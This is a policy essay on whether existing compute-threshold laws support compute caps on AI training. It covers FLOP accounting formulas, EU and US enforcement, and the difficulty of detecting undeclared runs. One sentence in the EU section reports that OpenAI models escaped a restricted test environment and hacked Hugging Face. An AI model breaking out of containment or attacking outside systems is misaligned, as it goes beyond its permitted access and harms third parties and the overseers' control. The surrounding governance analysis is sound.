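# Whether FLOP thresholds already in law show that compute caps are workable

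## Reporting thresholds, compute caps and the argument from one to the other

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which training an AI model triggers a legal consequence for the developer. Since 2023, lawmakers and one US president have set such thresholds, most of them at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, and have attached duties to report, document or manage risk. None of these thresholds makes the training itself unlawful. Some advocates of a compute cap, a stricter rule that would limit the size of training runs, cite the existing laws as a precedent. How far the precedent supports a cap depends on what the laws require of developers and what a cap would require.

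### Counting computation

To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly runs the model on data, measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Each elementary step in this arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in training.

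FLOP, a total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip or cluster can perform per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at top speed. In real training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Engineers call the share of top speed they achieve "utilisation".

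The newer H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time. The smaller cluster would pass 10^24 within three days.

Regulators chose training compute largely for convenience. Heim and Koessler point out that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be harmful.

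### From a presumption to a prohibition

The number alone does not determine how strict a law is. The same 10^25 could trigger a form or a ban.

The mildest consequence of crossing a threshold is a presumption. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. A duty to notify is stricter, since the developer must tell an authority about the model. The US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed this duty at 10^26 FLOP and also required developers to share the results of safety tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the "first living example" of a compute threshold, though President Trump later revoked the order. A duty to manage risk is stricter still. Providers above the EU threshold must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find,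 report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under all of these rules, a developer may start training without approval and answer questions along the way. Under a licensing rule, nobody may start until an authority agrees. A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set number of FLOP, with no option to seek approval.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses "cap" in another sense. Its "FLOP cap" limits the total operations a researcher or company may perform in a given period, and its "hardware cap" limits the computing capacity they may use. Such a FLOP cap restricts many small experiments taken together, whereas a cap on training runs stops only single runs that are too large.

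In practice, the stricter kinds of rule overlap, as successive treaty drafts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrate. MIRI wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a developer planning a medium-sized run to report it to an international agency. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, a period the agency can extend. The fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre. Both drafts ban runs above a higher threshold, but let the authority exempt some activities, including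 medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A ban with exemptions resembles a very strict licence, except that runs above the ceiling are refused by default.

### The ceilings on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them name a compute threshold: the MIRI draft; the "Compute Pause Button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI co-wrote; *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a book-length essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* lists these proposals' thresholds as follows.

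| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibited computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of a finished model) | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The MIRI figures match the draft agreement, though "monitoring" is too weak a word for the middle tier, where the inspectors' approval amounts to a licence. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so those models can't be recalled, but a treaty could still forbid training them much further. Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen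 H100s at top speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an illegal run on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be too slow to be practical.

The 10^25 entry is less well supported. In their section on thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals "often cite" as an initial ceiling, and say that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". That describes a trigger for review more than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may well reflect what the group had in mind, but under the passage's proposal a panel of experts would choose and revise the number.

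Aguirre's limits differ in scope because they apply to running AI systems as well as training them, and his 10^27 FLOP limit covers all the computation that goes into a system's output. At 10^25 FLOP, he proposes a reporting duty, whereas the table lists a licence requirement.

*A Narrow Path* is interesting mainly for how much its lead author, Miotti, has changed his proposed compute ceiling. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. *Taking control* (2023) recommended the same ceiling and described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the ceiling in Miotti's proposals had risen a thousandfold by 2025. Others have proposed ceilings in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes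 a scheme by Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25.

A cap at 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American order. It would forbid new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Both fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. They set the cap low on purpose, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that better methods will make a run of any given size produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presented the proposal again in May 2026.

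How useful these laws are as a precedent depends on where the cap is set. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would be ten times higher than even the 10^26 thresholds. Where a reporting law is in force, developers already have to disclose every run that such a cap would forbid, so the cap would add a harsher consequence for known runs. To enforce a cap at 10^24, an authority would first have to learn about a large class of runs that the main thresholds were designed to exclude.

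### The argument from precedent

Al Ramiah and colleagues make the argument briefly. They choose compute as the trigger for a pause because it is objective, allows early intervention and "builds on existing policy discussions", for which they cite the EU AI Act and the former US order. They also borrow the EU's method of keeping the threshold current, which lets the European Commission amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without taking a new law through Parliament. But they acknowledge that no existing regime governs compute in the way they propose, and they turn to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons for inspection and enforcement.

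Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more heavily on the precedent. He describes companies first notifying the government of a large training run, and later having to submit a risk assessment beforehand. In time, regulators might have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator is not satisfied, the run should not happen. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that "the first steps have already been taken", referring in part to the executive order that has since been revoked. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, sketches a similar path in which developers give notice before training, cloud computing providers check the notice before granting access, and a licensing system develops from this. It also cautions that self-reporting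 is no substitute for outside verification.

Someone can support reporting thresholds without supporting compute caps. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, and that any precaution based on it should be removable if it proves unnecessary. A permanent ban based on compute alone would go against that advice. Not all advocates of caps rely on the AI laws, either. Scher and colleagues support their ceiling by citing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped ships they had already built.

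None of these authors states the full argument. Getting from "compute thresholds are already law" to "a compute cap would work" requires something like the following four premises.

1. **Legislatures can write a compute line into law and keep it there.** Keeping it is the more demanding half. Scher and colleagues expect that their halt might have to last for decades, through many changes of government.
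2. **Authorities can tell when a developer crosses the line.** A reporting law gets its figures from developers who choose to comply. A ban also needs a way to find the run that nobody declared.
3. **Developers who obey a reporting duty would obey a ban.** Reporting costs a company staff time and some secrecy. A ban costs it the model, and perhaps its place in the market.
4. **Holding the line would hold back the models the cap is meant to stop.** The law counts operations, but the danger lies in what a model can do. The premise therefore depends on how tightly the two are linked and on whether they stay linked as training methods improve.

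The argument depends on all four. If one fails, a cap might still be a good idea, but its advocates would have to support it with other evidence, such as the record of arms control.

### What "workable" would have to mean

Scher and colleagues say of their own historical examples that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". A cap could be workable in the weak sense that a parliament can pass it and officials can administer it. People who want a cap care about a stronger sense, in which the forbidden runs do not take place and the models they fear are not built some other way.

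The stronger sense leaves less room for error than a reporting regime does. A reporting system that told an authority about nine large runs out of ten would be quite good, since the government would have a fair picture of the industry. A ban on something that might kill everyone could be worthless at the same detection rate, because one missed run is enough. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence cannot be allowed to happen even once. Catching a harmless model by mistake is also more serious under a cap, which prevents the model from being built, than under a reporting threshold, which only makes the developer fill in forms and run some tests.

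A workable cap would therefore need a threshold that officials can lower quickly as methods improve, a way to verify compute use when a developer won't cooperate, and penalties that outweigh the value of a frontier model. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would pose a security risk. The United States and China would then both have to agree to keep the change. How well the cap must work depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to slow the largest developers by a year or two could fairly call a cap workable despite a few violations and a somewhat outdated threshold, but the same cap would be a failure on MIRI's view of the danger.

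## What the laws required and how far they were enforced

A compute cap requires lawmakers to write a FLOP figure into law and leave it there. The laws, orders and bills that contain such a figure attach very different consequences to it. The table lists the main examples, including a California bill that never became law.

| Instrument | Threshold | Who it affects | Heaviest sanction | Outcome |
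|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological-sequence models); clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Developers and cluster owners | $10,000 fine or a year in prison | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
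| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Developers | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
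| US outbound-investment rule | 10^25 FLOP (10^24 for biological-sequence models) | American investors in Chinese developers | Twice the value of the deal; prison for wilful violations | Took effect in January 2025 |
| US export control on model weights | 10^26 FLOP | Exporters of unpublished weights | Export-control penalties | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |

### The EU's presumption

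Article 51 of the AI Act makes "high-impact capabilities" the test for systemic risk and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they will usually know before the training run ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands.

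The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the number of users and the model's autonomy. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Officials can therefore depart from the threshold in both directions. A cap would lose much of this flexibility, because officials could not examine a model whose training was prohibited.

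The Commission may change the threshold by delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. This is quick by EU standards, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not promised to update the figure. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

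The duties on systemic-risk models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to punish anyone who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A provider also risks a fine for answering an information request falsely or incompletely, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin.

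None of these powers lets the Commission stop a training run as such. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability in the EU, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it only for research outside the EU without breaking any EU rule. The closest is the power to require risk reduction, which the Commission might try to use against further training of a model already on the market, though that would be a strained reading of it.

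Even harm during testing may fall outside the Act. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Enforcement in this case was murky because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach in October. If the Act may not cover a hack by a model under test, it is a weak basis for banning the training that produced the model.

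### Four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. In September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

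In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November the Commission wanted more detail, including the number of incidents and changes to the companies' safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

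This is real enforcement, and it came quickly for a new regulator. But the questions made public so far are about incidents and safeguards, not the size of a training run. The 10^25 threshold helps determine which companies must answer the extra questions. The Commission has yet to show publicly what it would do about a provider that crossed the threshold and didn't report it.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the notification duty works. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official FAQ, refers to information received from providers and to "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but does not give the number of notifications. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a list of more than 180 organisations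 that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but mentions no list of systemic-risk models. Without that list, nobody outside the Commission can compare the models on sale with the models notified.

The office has few people for the work, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In March, an official complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The Commission could not yet fine them, so their behaviour may since have improved. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Such teams would bring officials much closer to training than any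 current EU power does.

### The American executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or planning to train models above the 10^26 threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their safety-test results, and their measures to protect the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, out of concern that even a fairly small model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

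The order also required anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power, but it set up no inspections to check these reports. Such a cluster would contain about 100,000 H100 chips running at top speed.

These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The department ran a pilot survey that year but did not publish the companies' answers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that had crossed the thresholds or planned to do so within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

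The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that Trump revoked many of Biden's orders upon taking office, so the revocation is weak evidence about compute thresholds in particular. It does show how easily a new president can undo a threshold set by executive order. Advocates of caps still cite the order, though it produced only a draft rule and a survey whose results were not published.

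### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in August 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The cost test would have kept the law from reaching smaller companies as computing became cheaper. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that further training, or fine-tuning, of a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model. The fine-tuning would also have had to meet a cost test of $10 million. With less fine-tuning, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original.

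SB 1047 came closer to regulating training than any other measure in the table. Before starting a training run, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. But the ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so a developer that met the other conditions could lawfully have built a model that was too dangerous to release.

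Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its use of model size as a criterion. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

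Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He could evidently accept a FLOP threshold when it triggered lighter requirements, as SB 53 has no conditional ban and doesn't require a shutdown capability. The law applies to anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or started to, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

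The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the industry. It would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run, the minimum cost at which SB 1047 would have applied. A company may publish a document to avoid that penalty, but it would hardly give up a model.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policies. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies gain the means to check what the companies say. More than ten months after the law took effect, the paper still described implementation as being at an early stage, with open choices about which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

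New York's RAISE Act had a similar history to California's two bills, but within a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

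### Two prohibitions tied to a FLOP number

The US government has also used compute thresholds to prohibit some investments and exports. The Treasury Department's outbound-investment rule forbids Americans to invest in a company from China, Hong Kong or Macau that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23, the investor must notify the Treasury. The rule binds only the American investor, so it does not limit what the Chinese company may train. Investors are expected to make reasonable inquiries about the system before investing, so in practice the compute figure often comes from the company seeking investment.

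The outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and President Trump left it in place. In December 2025 Congress put outbound investment controls into statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days. A prohibition tied to a FLOP threshold can therefore survive a change of government. But this one mainly targets a foreign rival, and American developers lose nothing from it.

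The export control on model weights would have affected American developers directly. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Framework, a wider rule on AI chips. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exemptions for trusted companies from allied countries. The control did not apply to published weights, or to unpublished models weaker than the best published one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Training in the United States remained legal at any scale. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework.

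The department kept its broader power over exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. Cornelißen cites the episode as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government had in practice begun to license models. The forced withdrawal was the harshest action the EU or the US had taken against a leading model by then, and it targeted two specific models that already existed.

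### How durable the thresholds have been

Legislatures can clearly write a compute threshold into law, which is the easier half of the first premise. It is less certain that they can keep it there. Thresholds in statutes have so far lasted better than those that depended on a president, with the Treasury rule as the exception. The EU's threshold survived a round of deregulation in 2026, when the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the duties on general-purpose models and their enforcement date unchanged. Still, the AI Act only entered into force in August 2024, and a record of a little over two years is weak evidence that a halt could last for decades, as Scher and colleagues say it might have to.

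The evidence is weaker still for prohibitions. Three times, American lawmakers or officials tied a FLOP figure to a ban that would have restricted domestic developers, and all three bans failed. The governor vetoed SB 1047, New York's ban was dropped in the final negotiations, and the export control was withdrawn before companies had to comply. Three cases from one country within 15 months don't prove that a cap is politically impossible, and a serious accident could change the politics quickly. But even these bans covered only release, use or export, and left training legal. The laws provide a precedent for thresholds that trigger disclosure and risk management, but not for a threshold above which training is illegal.

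## How training compute is counted and who can check the count

A FLOP threshold works only if somebody counts the FLOP, and under the existing laws developers do this for their own training runs. An authority that doubts a developer's figure has to check it, and an authority enforcing a ban also has to find runs that nobody declared. The second premise of the argument from precedent, that authorities can tell when a developer exceeds the threshold, depends on all three tasks. So far the laws provide evidence mainly about the developers' own counting.

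### Two formulas

The most detailed official counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe two counting methods and let providers use either one or a different method.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran:

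C = N · L · H · U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's top speed in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. One of the annex's examples is a one-billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. That is about 1.33 billion chip-seconds, which is N times L. Multiplying this by 989 trillion FLOP/s (H) and an assumed utilisation of 50% (U) gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission lists as 6.5 × 10^23.

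The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. For the same chip-hours, that range gives a total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the chips and the hours has to guess.

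The architecture method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which is why the formula multiplies by six. The annex applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

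This formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time, and Erben and colleagues count only those. If a model had 500 billion parameters but used 50 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate its training compute tenfold. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, though the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

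Erben and colleagues report that hardware and architecture estimates of training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two when some of the inputs were guesses. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's trade secrets.

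### What goes into the total

A developer also has to decide which operations to count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex applies the rule as follows.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
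| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one or used as its starting point | Training a "parent" model from which this one learned by distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of a parent model, which is often larger. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

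Experts can reasonably count compute differently. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, since a developer can store the data and train other models on it. For a mixture of experts built from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP, they would by default count only the largest component's 10^25, whereas the Commission's rule on combined weights would add all ten and reach 10^26.

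A cap would need a different list from the EU's. The Commission's list counts the compute that contributed to a particular model, so it can leave out failed experiments. A cap on training runs would apply to each run, so a run above the ceiling would break the rule even if the developer discarded the result. The exclusion for distillation would matter less under a cap, because the parent model's training run would also have to stay below the ceiling.

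### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, which could put it on either side of the EU threshold of 10^25. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24.

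A threshold that works as a filter can tolerate this, because the Commission can depart from the EU line in both directions.

Under a ban, the same error could decide whether a model is legal, so lawmakers would need a rule for borderline cases. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, they could require the whole margin of error to fall below the cap, which would limit developers to an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24. They could instead judge legality by the reported figure alone and accept true totals of up to 1.3 × 10^25. Or they could require the authority to show that even the bottom of the range exceeds the cap. The authority could then act only on reports above 1.43 × 10^25, when the true total might be as high as 1.86 × 10^25, nearly twice the limit.

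The safest option is to require the whole margin of error to fit under the cap. Developers would lose about 23% of the compute the cap nominally allows, but they could recover some of it by measuring more accurately as training proceeds and stopping in time. The margin can therefore be handled in drafting the cap, which makes it a weak argument against having one.

### Checking a declared figure

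Developers can evidently count their own compute, since it is too expensive not to track. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. They recommend that developers notify the authority in the days or weeks before a large run, when developers settle the model's design and commit the chips. A cap would need this early notice because an authority has to act before the run ends.

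Checking a developer's figure is harder. The simplest check is to ask for both the hardware and architecture estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, this check might catch a gross understatement but could not show that a run was 30% over a cap.

Officials could also compare the declared figure with electricity use or cloud companies' billing records. Billing records show how much computing a customer had available, and so the maximum size of the run. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to get these records. Erben and colleagues caution that comparing documents cannot reliably expose fraud and that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

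No threshold regime has built a system for independently checking the compute figures that companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rules, the American executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme in April 2026. All three relied on companies' own figures, and none had a technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant run. The state laws in California and New York likewise depend on documents that developers write.

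### Finding a run that nobody declared

Officials can investigate a declared figure, but to find an undeclared run they first need to know who has enough computing power to carry one out. Executive Order 14110 would have helped, because its cluster-reporting duty applied whether or not the owner was training a model. The duty covered machines linked by fast networks in a single data centre (Federal Register, 2023). The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

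With both kinds of report, officials could have compared the declared training runs with the clusters capable of them. If a company owned a very large cluster but reported no large run, officials would have had reason to ask why. The information would still have come from private companies, but not always from the developer.

The Commerce Department's draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company that fell below the thresholds to keep reporting until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. The draft covered clusters with network speeds of at least 300 gigabits per second, up from just over 100 in the order, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The Defense Production Act, on which the draft relied, also allows the government to inspect records and premises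 and to take sworn testimony. So the department had legal authority, at least on paper, to check reports on site.

Ansari takes the order as proof that compute reporting is administratively feasible. That is reasonable for the department's 2024 survey, which went to companies it had already identified, but less so for the quarterly cluster reports, which never got beyond a draft.

The order's cluster threshold was also designed for large runs. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. To enforce a cap at 10^24 FLOP, a government would need a register that includes much smaller clusters.

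### Why obeying a reporting duty is easier

The third premise is that developers who obey a reporting duty would also obey a cap. The objection is that a developer can keep its model under a reporting duty but would have to give it up under a cap, perhaps while suspecting that a competitor had kept its own.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) predict that developers will probably carry out large training runs in a few large data centres while such runs are legal. If an agreement prohibits them, anyone who attempts one will probably do so in secret. Even a perfect record of notifications under the EU's law would therefore be weak evidence that developers would respect a ban.

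Supporters of caps can reply that companies have other reasons not to cheat, such as EU fines and the risk of losing access to the EU market. Employees may also report violations, and EU law protects whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues add that few companies have clusters large enough to cross the EU threshold, and that these clusters are in relatively few places, so the authority has few companies to investigate.

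How well fines deter depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose breaking a cap would earn a company $5 billion and the authority has a 50% chance of detecting it. If the company could keep the profits, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make breaking the cap unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches that amount only for a company with annual turnover above $333 billion. If the authority also confiscated the profits, a fine above $5 billion would be enough. Removing the model from the market therefore adds a good deal to the fine's deterrent effect, although it would not deter a company that wanted a powerful model for its own research.

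The best part of the reply is probably that there are few large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They consider sites with about 10,000 or more H100s mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. This favours a high cap over a low one, because a training run near 10^27 FLOP needs far more chips than one near 10^24.

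All this makes premise 3 plausible for a large company that sells its models openly and has thousands of employees. But the support comes mostly from the industry's economics and from enforcement powers that a government would have to use, and little of it comes from the reporting laws themselves.

### When the suspect is a state

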